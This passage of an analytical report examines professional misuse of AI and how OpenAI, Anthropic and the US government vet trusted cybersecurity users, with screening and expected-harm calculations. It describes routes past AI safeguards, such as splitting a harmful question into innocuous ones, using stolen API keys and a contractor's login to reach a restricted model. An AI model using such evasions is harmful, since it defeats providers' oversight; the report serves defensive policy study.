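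An anonymous survey can reveal fraud that employers miss, but these figures look too high. Nine percent of respondents claimed to have built their own AI tool for making fake receipts, which would be about a quarter of the forgers. Some probably answered carelessly. Emburse also has an interest in the result, since its press release calls AI-powered detection the only effective defence against such fraud.

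AppZen's count of about four forgers per company suggests a lower rate. If 40 percent of staff were forgers, a firm of 100 people would have 40. AppZen counts only the fakes its software detects, so its figure is too low. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two, and neither figure is a usable base rate.

The growing share of AI-made fakes in AppZen's data also doesn't show that more people are cheating. AI-made receipts rose from none of the fakes it detected in March 2025 to 14 percent that September, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, and 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. The share would rise just as fast if a company caught 100 fakes every month and the forgers merely switched from templates to AI. AppZen's technology chief says that fakes remain an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

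### Who AI companies ban

Dishonest employees hardly appear in the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish on accounts they have banned for misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two scams, an attempt to approach American officials through a supposed consulting firm, and four covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more influence campaigns. None of these nine operations involved someone cheating an employer. The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include deceptive employment schemes, but those involved outsiders posing as employees.

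At least two of the nine operations involved people doing their jobs. One user had links to Chinese law enforcement and used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a campaign to silence critics, which had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. When he asked for help planning an operation against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, but his later reports suggest the operation went ahead anyway. In the other case, the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In both cases, the users' employers would presumably have vouched for them.

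Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. Several offenders in the report had respectable occupations. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and the political slant changed depending on who was paying. The network published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response.

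Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, used Claude to look for flaws in security products and targeted about fifty organisations. Two members were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Within a year or two, he would have had a CV that satisfied most checks of professional role.

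Anthropic linked one attacker to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted. A provider that accepted bug bounties as proof of good faith would have counted both payments in the attacker's favour.

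Outsiders also fake professional status. OpenAI's February report describes scammers, probably working from Cambodia, who ran at least six fictitious law firms and used ChatGPT to produce false attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association card. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* covers three people indicted for allegedly using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. A provider that accepts a photograph of a membership card could be fooled by a similar forgery.

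The largest set of banned accounts has no information on occupation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the likely damage. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. Among people already caught, expertise was a weak predictor of how dangerous they were. The analysis can't show whether experts are more or less likely to misuse AI in the first place.

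### Sorting the cases

The table leaves out the careless lawyer and the frauds that were only about AI.

| Offender | What the AI did | Who found it | Type of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees claiming expenses | Made fake receipts | Employers, using AppZen's software | Position-limited |
| KPMG audit partner | Helped answer an exam question | The employer's monitoring | Position-limited |
| Fired government contractor | Advised on clearing logs (alleged) | Criminal investigators | Position-limited |
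| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Edited reports on a campaign against critics | OpenAI | Position-limited |
| French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote fake news | Anthropic | Neither |
| Changsha hacking group | Searched for software flaws and wrote attack code | Anthropic | Closest to capability-limited |

Nothing suggests that any of these people needed more than an ordinary account. The advertising agency didn't need a special position either, because anyone can register a website and fill it with articles.

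The Changsha group is harder to classify. Capability-limited misuse requires help that ordinary accounts are refused, and this group got its help from Anthropic's generally available models until the company banned it. Anthropic forbids such use and tries to block it, so the case would be capability-limited if the safeguards had worked. But tighter access to the strongest models would clearly have made no difference in any of the cases where professionals abused their own jobs.

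### Why office forgery goes unseen

Employers and police caught the first three offenders in the table, and AI companies caught the rest. Each found the kind of misuse it could see. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company learns of misuse from its own detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. In one case, a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led the company to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. A finance department that catches a fake receipt has no obvious reason to tell an AI company, and may not know whose product made the receipt.

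The requests also look harmless. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used AI to develop malware, which is a distinctive request. Someone who asks for a $48 restaurant bill, however, could be designing a prop or testing accounting software. AppZen's forgers made about two receipts each, too few to form a pattern, whereas the French agency sent thousands of requests in an identical format. Even if a provider noticed a $100 forgery, it would be unlikely to include it in a report on notable and novel threats.

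Apparent misuse by a professional can also be someone else's work. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so his requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Employers are better placed to notice misuse, at least when they provide the AI tool, as KPMG's monitoring shows. In Emburse's survey, 40 percent of the Americans who had faked a receipt used a tool their employer paid for. The rest did not, and employer monitoring is unlikely to reach a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

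## How AI companies verify trusted users, and what is known of failures

Unlike the professionals in those cases, security specialists often need more than an ordinary account, because much of their work is attacking software to find its weaknesses, and AI models refuse many requests that sound like an attack. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each opened a trusted access programme for them, and the US government began approving some customers itself.

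### The argument for asking who the user is

When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose purpose is unclear. A developer might send it to repair the code, and an attacker might send it about code he plans to attack. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers have also hindered honest people.

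Wybitul adds that an attacker can exploit the ambiguity by splitting one harmful question into several that look like textbook questions, none alarming enough to refuse. If the provider asks for credentials before answering, the attacker can't get the answers through clever wording alone.

Most users would barely notice if a provider required verification for every question about pathogens. Wybitul estimates that this would slow down only 0.85 percent of queries, while some existing filters already refuse about 0.5 percent by mistake. The burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, though each would have to pass the check only once.

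Wybitul also argues that where a provider currently refuses everyone, verification can only help, because honest users gain access and safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all bad actors. Wybitul offers no evidence that a check would deter that many. An ID check deters people who are afraid of being traced, but the embezzlers Cressey studied and spies such as Ana Montes worked for years under their own names.

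The two companies initially differed widely on how many users should get access. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Objective criteria are fairer and allow a company to process thousands of people, but anyone can learn the criteria and work to meet them, as Montes and Kendall Myers did when they took jobs with access to secrets.

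Another justification for these programmes holds even if the check stops few attackers. OpenAI expected other providers to release models with strong hacking skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wanted defenders to have its models first so they could repair software before attackers caught up.

Anthropic has some evidence that this works. According to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal, organisations with early access found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 flaws, including some from Anthropic's own scanning, were rated critical or high severity by October. The count comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. It doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners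 would have found with ordinary models, or how many they have repaired.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, which can examine software for flaws without the source code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists early participants, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike.

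An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid account and prove her identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the verification company Persona checks her government ID and other signals, such as the health of her device. She also needs a hardware security key, a small physical device she must have with her at each login. OpenAI first told existing members to have one by 1 September 2026, but its help page now gives 1 October as the deadline.

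A hardware key protects well against someone who steals a user's password, because nobody can copy the secret stored inside the key. It does not stop the user from misusing her own access or lending the key to a friend.

Once approved, she joins a tier called Daybreak Blue and can switch on reduced refusals for some models, including GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. To get fewer refusals on those models, or to use special cyber models, a user needs Daybreak Red, which, with a few exceptions, is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. So the quick check on individuals, based mostly on documents, unlocks much less than the slower review of organisations.

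An organisation applies once, through an administrator, and describes its security work. Under OpenAI's terms for companies, the customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, is responsible for everything they do with it, and may not share or sell that access without permission. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse and report any change that makes its application inaccurate. If someone breaks these terms and a third party sues, the customer pays.

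The last rule gives employers a reason to supervise their staff, and the duty to report could give AI companies the tips from employers that they otherwise lack. But an employer that reports an employee's misuse also admits its own liability. Some employers in ACFE's survey did not report fraud to the police because they feared bad publicity, and there is no obvious reason to expect employers to be more open about AI misuse.

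OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside the company's other safeguards, which include automated monitoring for suspicious activity.

### Anthropic's programme

For six months Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and a separate programme relaxed the safeguards on less specialised models for vetted security teams. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

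| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, vetted with the US government | 25 |

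Every tier includes the Mythos models and forbids some things outright, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Individuals show a physical ID document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of the applicant's testing work. A testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted report or a client reference.

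Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is a sensible response to forged credentials. It also shortens the chain of guardians that worried Shapiro, since Anthropic can consult an accreditation body directly.

These checks establish that the firm is real and competent. The two higher tiers also address conduct by requiring the organisation to attest that it has background checks in place. As ACFE's survey showed, fraudsters often pass such checks.

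The employer also decides who gets access, because an administrator can add colleagues without a new application. In the higher tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team that the organisation named. If the incident response company that employed one of the 2023 ransomware attackers had been approved for Defense Access, it could have added him.

Defense Access applies to every user on Anthropic's Team plan, which is aimed at smaller groups. A small security firm that gets approval for its analysts therefore also gives its bookkeeper a model with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic advises larger customers not to grant this access to staff who don't do security work, but a Team customer can't follow that advice without switching plans.

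In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system authorises each test in advance. Köbis's experiments suggest that having to state this outright would deter some liars. However, the organisation confirms it in its application, so a dishonest tester doesn't have to lie explicitly each time she starts the model.

Anthropic also explained in October that it looks beyond an organisation's identity when deciding whether to turn it away. It considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such criteria might have kept out the employer of the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement.

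None of the tiers changes Anthropic's safeguards in biology. A virologist at a company with Specialized Access gets the same refusals about pathogens as any other customer, even though a question about viruses is Wybitul's main example of a problem verification could solve. A credential in one field is poor evidence of a legitimate need in another, so it makes sense that access in one doesn't extend to the other.

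### Approval by the US government

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both offline to comply, days after unveiling them. One likely reason is that the company couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals.

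On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the administration's request, only about 20 government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos. Officials may have been judging the users more than the model, since Mythos was going to a few chosen organisations and Fable to the public.

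Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed sources, that officials were dictating through a programme called Gold Eagle which companies got access (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over the "trusted partner" scheme, which lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release.

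OpenAI called its restriction temporary and later offered GPT-5.6 Sol to ordinary accounts with standard safeguards. Government vetting has lasted longer at the highest level of Anthropic's programme, where officials help review every new applicant for Specialized Access.

Nationality is easy to verify, but it is a crude guide to the risk of betrayal. Montes and Hanssen, for example, were Americans who spied against the United States. A better reason for caution is that a foreign government may be able to force a company to hand over its access. That risk depends on where the company operates, not on the citizenship of an engineer in California.

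### The checks compared

| Programme | Identity | Role | Conduct | Records | What ends access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (Blue) | ID document, device signals, hardware key | OpenAI may ask about security work | Automated monitoring of requests | Kept by default | Losing the paid plan or hardware key, breaking policy |
| OpenAI, organisations (Blue or Red) | Applicant's ID, company details | Description of security work | Automated monitoring, customer's duty to report | Kept by default, with separate agreements for some | False or outdated application, misuse, OpenAI's discretion |
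| Anthropic, Defense | ID document, business registration | Description of security work | Automated flags with human review | Compulsory, with some exemptions | Breaking policy, serving outside customers without approval |
| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized | As for Defense | Accreditations, certified staff, test reports | Attested background checks, automated flags with human review | As for Defense | As for Defense |
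| US government, June 2026 | Nationality for the Anthropic models | Officials approved customers | No published check | Not known | Government decision |

The companies mostly check identity and role at the start, and assess conduct mainly afterwards, through monitoring. If Schouten is right that insiders usually form their intentions after they are hired, monitoring is a reasonable place for the companies to put their effort.

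Monitoring works only if the provider can see what the user does, but some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. OpenAI warned in April that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements, and on customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose. It requires zero-retention customers of GPT-6 Cyber to set up what it calls private safety processing. Anthropic makes retention a condition of its programme but exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations may have good reasons for secrecy, but Anthropic would find their insiders the hardest to catch.

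Several of the rules deal with access that lasts longer than it should, as the Akhter twins' logins did. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a fired engineer who kept one could use it for a week at most. Anthropic already refuses API keys in the higher tiers, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them for Defense Access.

### Known failures

In the best-documented breach, a small group in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026 and used it regularly from then on. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes this account to Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,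 2026) adds that they guessed where to find the model with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from another AI company, Mercor.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It told reporters it had no sign that the activity had spread further or affected its own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* carries the company's statement. The investigation doesn't seem to have produced a public report.

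According to Bloomberg's source, the group didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. That is plausible, but anyone close to the group had an obvious reason to say so. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the 40 chosen organisations probably had access. He also thought China must have gained access already, but that is a guess.

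The breach came through a contractor to Anthropic itself, so even a perfect check on the 40 organisations wouldn't have prevented it. Lindner's arithmetic therefore doesn't explain this breach, though it is a good reason to worry about large programmes. The contractor resembles the cleared accomplices in Herbig's spy cases. Under Anthropic's October rules, outside testers hired by its customers must apply through their own firm. A provider needs rules at least as strict for its own suppliers.

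OpenAI found what it calls a technical issue in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and asked those users to apply again. Posts on its forum, such as *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, describe verified users losing access around 19 August 2026 and may concern the same error. One user had received a welcome message the day before losing access.

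OpenAI apologised for the disruption but didn't specify the error on its help page. Wrongly rejected applicants would have had no access to remove, so the system may have approved some people without a proper check, or approved the right people and failed to record it. Either way, the case shows that a single fault in automated verification can affect many accounts at once. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed check, so an honest researcher who is turned away has few options beyond trying again.

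Stolen access is a risk in both programmes. The hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on Claude with stolen keys did not use a trusted access programme, but he would have gained more by stealing from a verified customer. OpenAI and Anthropic require hardware keys, short-lived API keys and company-controlled devices mostly to guard against this kind of theft, and these measures are likely to work better against thieves than against colluding insiders.

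Neither company's programme rules include the number of verified users removed for abuse, so outsiders cannot work out a base rate. The earlier evidence is consistent with a wide range of rates. If OpenAI has verified 5,000 individuals and they misbehave as often as American financial advisers, 0.6 percent of whom get a new misconduct entry each year, about 30 of them will do so each year. If the same 5,000 are as trustworthy as Americans with security clearances, at most one in 200,000 of whom is likely to start spying in a given year, OpenAI can expect at most one case in about 40 years.

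The true rate may be closer to the advisers' rate for minor breaches, such as testing a system without proper permission, and closer to the spies' rate for serious attacks. Both companies could narrow the estimate by publishing figures from their records, without naming anyone, on how many accounts they have verified, how many of those they closed for misuse and what those users had tried to do.

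### Open models and resold access

People who fail the checks, or never try them, can get AI help elsewhere. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's models without permission.

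Much of that software began as a tool for authorised testing. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent example, and attackers reportedly used it to break into systems at the European Commission in October. According to the agency, these tools exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new abilities, but they work fast and cheaply and search more thoroughly than a person would. They are also easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

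Most of the attacks in the NCSC's account were not limited by model capability. The attackers could have done the same things more slowly without a model, and the models they used were good enough. Keeping Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber from them would have made little difference to these attacks, though it may have prevented others that needed a more capable model.

The NCSC's evidence shows that open and resold models are available and that criminals are using them, which is the condition under which displacement seems most likely, but it doesn't prove displacement. Proving it would require finding attackers who switched to these models because a provider had tightened its rules, as Honigsberg and colleagues followed brokers from one regulator to another. Some of these attackers probably chose open models because they were cheap, and had never used anything else.

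It is also unclear what the resellers are selling. They may mostly offer ordinary accounts, which would let a buyer hide his identity but leave the standard safeguards in place. Reselling a verified account would be far more serious, but the NCSC's remarks don't indicate that this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to pass on restricted access, though a contractual ban does little to deter a customer who has already decided to break the law.

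When an attacker buys access from a reseller, the provider still receives his requests and can close the account, although it will be in somebody else's name. If he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no provider receives his requests.

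## Does checking status target the right misuse?

A provider can't check people who use open models. For everyone else, the value of a check depends on what they need from AI and whether they already have access to it.

### Matching checks to misuse

A thief with no security experience might want a restricted model to write his attacks. An identity check may deter him, since it links his name to whatever he does next, but he will pass if he is willing to show his passport. A role check works much better against him because he has no employer or accreditation to cite, and a forged certificate won't help if the provider checks with the issuer. His best route is through someone who has already passed, as when outsiders used a contractor's login to reach Mythos Preview.

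The security researcher's passport and job are genuine. Unless she has been caught before, her past conduct looks fine too, so the provider can stop her only by noticing how she uses the model.

The accountant with the nonexistent supplier never applies for anything. A provider could also require ID from ordinary users, but it would learn only her name and that she wanted an invoice template. Her employer could stop her by requiring a second person to approve new suppliers.

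| | Identity check | Role check | Check on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who wants restricted help | Deters some | Stops most | Stops known offenders |
| Verified user who abuses access | Helps investigators afterwards | Stops only those who no longer hold the job | Old records stop few, but monitoring may catch misuse under way |
| Professional with an ordinary account | Helps investigators at most | Stops nobody | The employer can see the offence, but the provider sees little of it |

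Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions on the strongest models may have worked, or people who abuse those models may be harder to catch. Anthropic also released them only partway through the period the cases cover, and gave few customers access to Mythos. Even so, the cases confirm that serious misuse doesn't require the strongest models.

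### A screening calculation

Suppose 10,000 professionals apply for a restricted model and 10 of them will misuse it. The provider runs a background check and rejects everyone it flags, including 5 percent of the honest applicants. The table shows the results if the check catches 12 percent of the misusers and if it catches 35 percent.

| | Catches 12% | Catches 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers rejected | 1.2 | 3.5 |
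| Misusers admitted | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Honest people rejected | 500 | 500 |
| Honest people rejected per misuser | 416 | 143 |
| Misusers per 10,000 people admitted | 9.3 | 6.8 |

All the inputs are illustrative. The 12 percent is the share of background checks on the fraudsters in ACFE's data that had raised a concern. The 35 percent is the estimated share of new misconduct among American financial advisers that came from advisers who already had a record. The 10 misusers and the 5 percent are assumptions.

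The weaker check does better than chance, since it flags misusers at more than twice the rate it flags honest people. But it still admits about nine of the ten misusers, and it lowers the rate of misuse among the people admitted by only 7 percent. The stronger check lowers that rate by about a third, which is worthwhile, and flags the same share of honest applicants.

Screening is difficult mostly because misusers are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example. If police give a lie detector test to suspects, half of whom are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81 percent chance of being guilty. If an agency gives the same test to employees, one in 1,000 of whom is guilty, an employee who fails has a 0.4 percent chance of being guilty. The council found that the base rate affects the number of false positives far more than the test's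 accuracy does.

A background check would therefore be more useful to a provider when run on accounts that already look suspicious. If monitoring picks out 100 accounts, 10 of which belong to misusers, the weaker check flags about one misuser and four or five honest people, few enough for someone to phone each of them.

### Why 12 percent is probably too low

ACFE's figure covers only people whom employers hired. Suppose 100 people who will go on to commit fraud apply for jobs, and background checks raise concerns about 35 of them. Employers turn away 26 of the 35 and hire the other nine, along with the 65 whose checks found nothing. Examiners later investigate these 74, of whom only nine, or 12 percent, had a worrying check. Nobody knows what share of warnings employers act on, but if it is about three-quarters, a check that flags 35 percent of future fraudsters can appear to flag only 12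 percent in ACFE's data.

Screening also keeps some people from applying because they expect to fail. The National Research Council points out that a screening test can deter spies even if it is so lenient that it identifies almost none of them, as long as employees don't know how lenient it is. An AI provider that publishes its criteria treats applicants more fairly but loses some of this deterrence.

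The 12 percent figure could be too high for the checks AI companies run on individuals, though. Employers in ACFE's survey often checked criminal records, past jobs or credit, and a provider learns none of this from a passport and a selfie.

Honest people fare better if a flag leads to a review instead of a rejection. At half an hour each, reviewing 500 people takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work. That would be worthwhile if it stopped a serious attack. However, the one misuser among them will probably have an innocent explanation ready too, and the reviewer has little to check it against.

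### When extra power for insiders costs too much

The expected harm from a group of users is:

users × misuse rate × harm per case × chance of escaping detection

Detection here means that someone stops the misuse before it does damage.

Whether status-based access lowers this total depends on what the provider would otherwise do. If it would release a powerful model to everyone, checking status almost certainly helps, because professionals get the model either way and most outsiders don't. If it would keep the model to itself, admitting verified people can only add misuse. The provider then has to justify the added harm by the good those people do, such as the thousands of serious flaws found by organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

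The difficult case is a provider that applies the same safeguards to everyone, loose enough for security staff to work and tight enough to hinder attackers. If it checks professional status, it can tighten safeguards for the public and relax them for professionals. In the example below, 100 of a million ordinary users attempt misuse, and the 9,500 professionals include the nine whom the weaker background check missed. All figures are illustrative.

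| | Cases | Harm per case | Chance of escaping detection | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same safeguards for all** | | | | |
| Ordinary users | 100 | $20,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 |
| Professionals | 9 | $20,000 | 50% | $90,000 |
| **Status-based access** | | | | |
| Ordinary users | 100 | $10,000 | 50% | $500,000 |
| Verified professionals | 9 | $50,000 | 80% | $360,000 |

Ordinary users do half as much harm per case because the model now refuses them more often. Verified professionals do more, and they escape detection more often because the provider expects them to ask for attack code. In this example, the scheme still reduces total harm from $1,090,000 to $860,000.

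Checking status stops reducing total losses when the harm per case by professionals reaches about $82,000. At that level, nine cases with an 80 percent chance of escape cause an expected loss of $590,000, which cancels the whole saving. The check is therefore worthwhile only if it makes a dishonest professional less than about four times as harmful as before.

A better background check raises the break-even harm a little, from $82,000 to about $110,000 if it catches 35 percent of misusers instead of 12. Halving the professionals' chance of escaping detection, from 80 to 40 percent, raises it to $164,000. These results depend on the invented inputs, but they illustrate the more general point that monitoring applies to all misusers, while even the stronger check misses about two-thirds of them.

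Displacement lowers the break-even point. If half of the outsiders the provider refuses can get equally good help from an open model, they still do $20,000 of harm each, and the break-even point falls to $47,000. The scheme in the table, where the figure for professionals is $50,000, would then do slightly more harm than it prevents. If every outsider can switch, the scheme prevents no harm by outsiders to offset the harm by insiders.

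An average based on typical cases can also miss rare disasters. If one insider case in 1,000 caused $1 billion of damage, that case alone would raise the average harm per case by $1 million, far above the level at which the scheme breaks even. But if outsiders could cause the same disaster under the old shared safeguards, the case for shutting them out would be very strong, since there are many more of them. The provider of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore need to estimate who could do the worst damage with it, which is harder than estimating the harm in a typical case.

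None of these quantities is known for AI. Harm per case would be the hardest to measure, because a provider rarely learns what happens after a conversation ends.

### What status checks do well

A small group is much easier to watch than a large one. Suppose each user runs ten sessions a week and a provider's staff can read 1,000 sessions a week. With 9,500 verified users, staff can read about one session in 95, so if someone misuses the model in 20 sessions, there is a 19 percent chance that staff read at least one of them. With a million users, the chance is 0.2 percent. Automated filters would improve both figures by choosing which sessions staff read, but they would still flag far more innocent sessions from the larger group.

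Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. Someone banned from an ordinary account may return the next day with a new email address, but someone who had to show a passport would need another person's to return. This benefit doesn't require the check to reveal anything about the applicant's character. The provider must still identify the right person, though, and when a thief uses a stolen login, the evidence points to its owner.

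Verified professionals also have more to lose. An accredited tester whose provider reports her for breaking into a network could lose her job and accreditation, while an anonymous teenager risks much less. The argument is reasonable, but the penalties are often milder than they look, as the later careers of dismissed financial advisers show. A provider can't make those penalties harsher, but it can withdraw a tool that a dishonest professional needs for her work.

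A status check need not end in a yes or no. Wybitul suggests that when it is unclear whether an answer falls into a restricted category, the system could let the model respond but log more and add a safety review before the user sees the answer. Similarly, a newly verified user might get restricted help with closer logging for a few months, which would give the provider information about her conduct that no document contains.

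### What status checks miss

The main problem with checking status is that people who misuse a model may have clean records, and those who pass most easily may also do the most damage. In ACFE's cases, frauds by senior people caused by far the largest losses. An executive steals more partly because he controls more money, but a senior security tester doesn't control a stranger's network, so an AI provider can't assume the same gap among its users. Still, the tester knows which flaws matter and what a routine request looks like, and both make the model more useful to her.

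Colleagues can also collude, and two or more people took part in 49 percent of ACFE's cases. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone fraudster and $324,000 for a group of three or more. Larger schemes may need more people, so collusion may not explain all of that difference. Collusion is a particular weakness for an access programme because an organisation's administrator can add an accomplice whom the provider never examines individually.

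Checking status burdens honest people who lack the right credentials. A self-taught researcher in a country without a recognised certificate may be as skilled and trustworthy as a certified tester in London. Wybitul acknowledges that certificate checks could shut out legitimate researchers, and proposes that providers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve such people manually. Manual approval is slow, and it brings back the personal judgement that objective criteria were supposed to replace.

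Excluding them can also reduce security. The National Research Council made this point about agencies that lose essential staff to false positives or scare off good applicants. If a hospital's only IT technician can't get a model to examine the hospital's software, a flaw may remain until an attacker finds it. In the screening example, the provider rejects 500 honest professionals to stop one or a few misusers, and the formula for expected harm doesn't include the attacks those 500 might have prevented.

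### Controls on opportunity

Situational crime prevention means preventing particular crimes by changing the setting in which they happen. Its advocates group 25 techniques under five aims: to increase the effort a crime takes, increase the risk, reduce the reward, reduce provocations and remove excuses. A shop that keeps little cash in the till at night reduces the reward for robbing it, whoever the robber is. Benson notes that the approach assumes offenders are rational.

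In *Explaining White-Collar Crime*, Benson and Simpson suggest thinking of the opportunity for white-collar crime in terms of lure and the credibility of oversight. A trusted access programme increases the lure by giving users a more powerful tool. If the provider assumes verified users need less watching, it also weakens the oversight.

Practitioners write a "script" of a crime, stage by stage, to find places to intervene. In one case, an employee of a British local council waited for his colleagues to go home, then used their unlocked computers to set up a false customer account and approve fictitious invoices. The council had divided these steps between several people so that no one could commit the fraud alone, but the unlocked computers let him act as all of them. An automatic screen lock might have stopped him without anyone having to judge his character.

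The table does the same for the security researcher, and shows which part of the harm formula each control lowers.

| Control | What she would have to get past | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and role checks | A request for a genuine passport and job | Number of users |
| Record check | A search of her past | Misuse rate |
| Access limited to a task | A list of networks whose owners have agreed to a test | Harm per case |
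| Independent review of logs | A reviewer who asks why she is attacking this network | Chance of escaping detection |
| Surprise audit | A call to the client she says she is working for | Chance of escaping detection |
| Tip line | A colleague or victim who becomes suspicious | Chance of escaping detection |
| Expiry and re-checking | A renewal after she has left the job | Number of users |

The best evidence that such controls change behaviour comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) concludes that employee misconduct depends partly on managers' policies, not only on people's ethics. Five firms installed theft-monitoring software at 392 restaurants. The installations happened at different times, so the researchers could compare the change at restaurants that had just installed the software with the change over the same weeks at those that hadn't yet.

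Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior and much less because dishonest workers left. This matters for the choice between screening and supervision. If theft had fallen because thieves left, a better hiring check might have achieved the same thing. Instead, many workers who had stolen while unobserved stopped once they were being watched.

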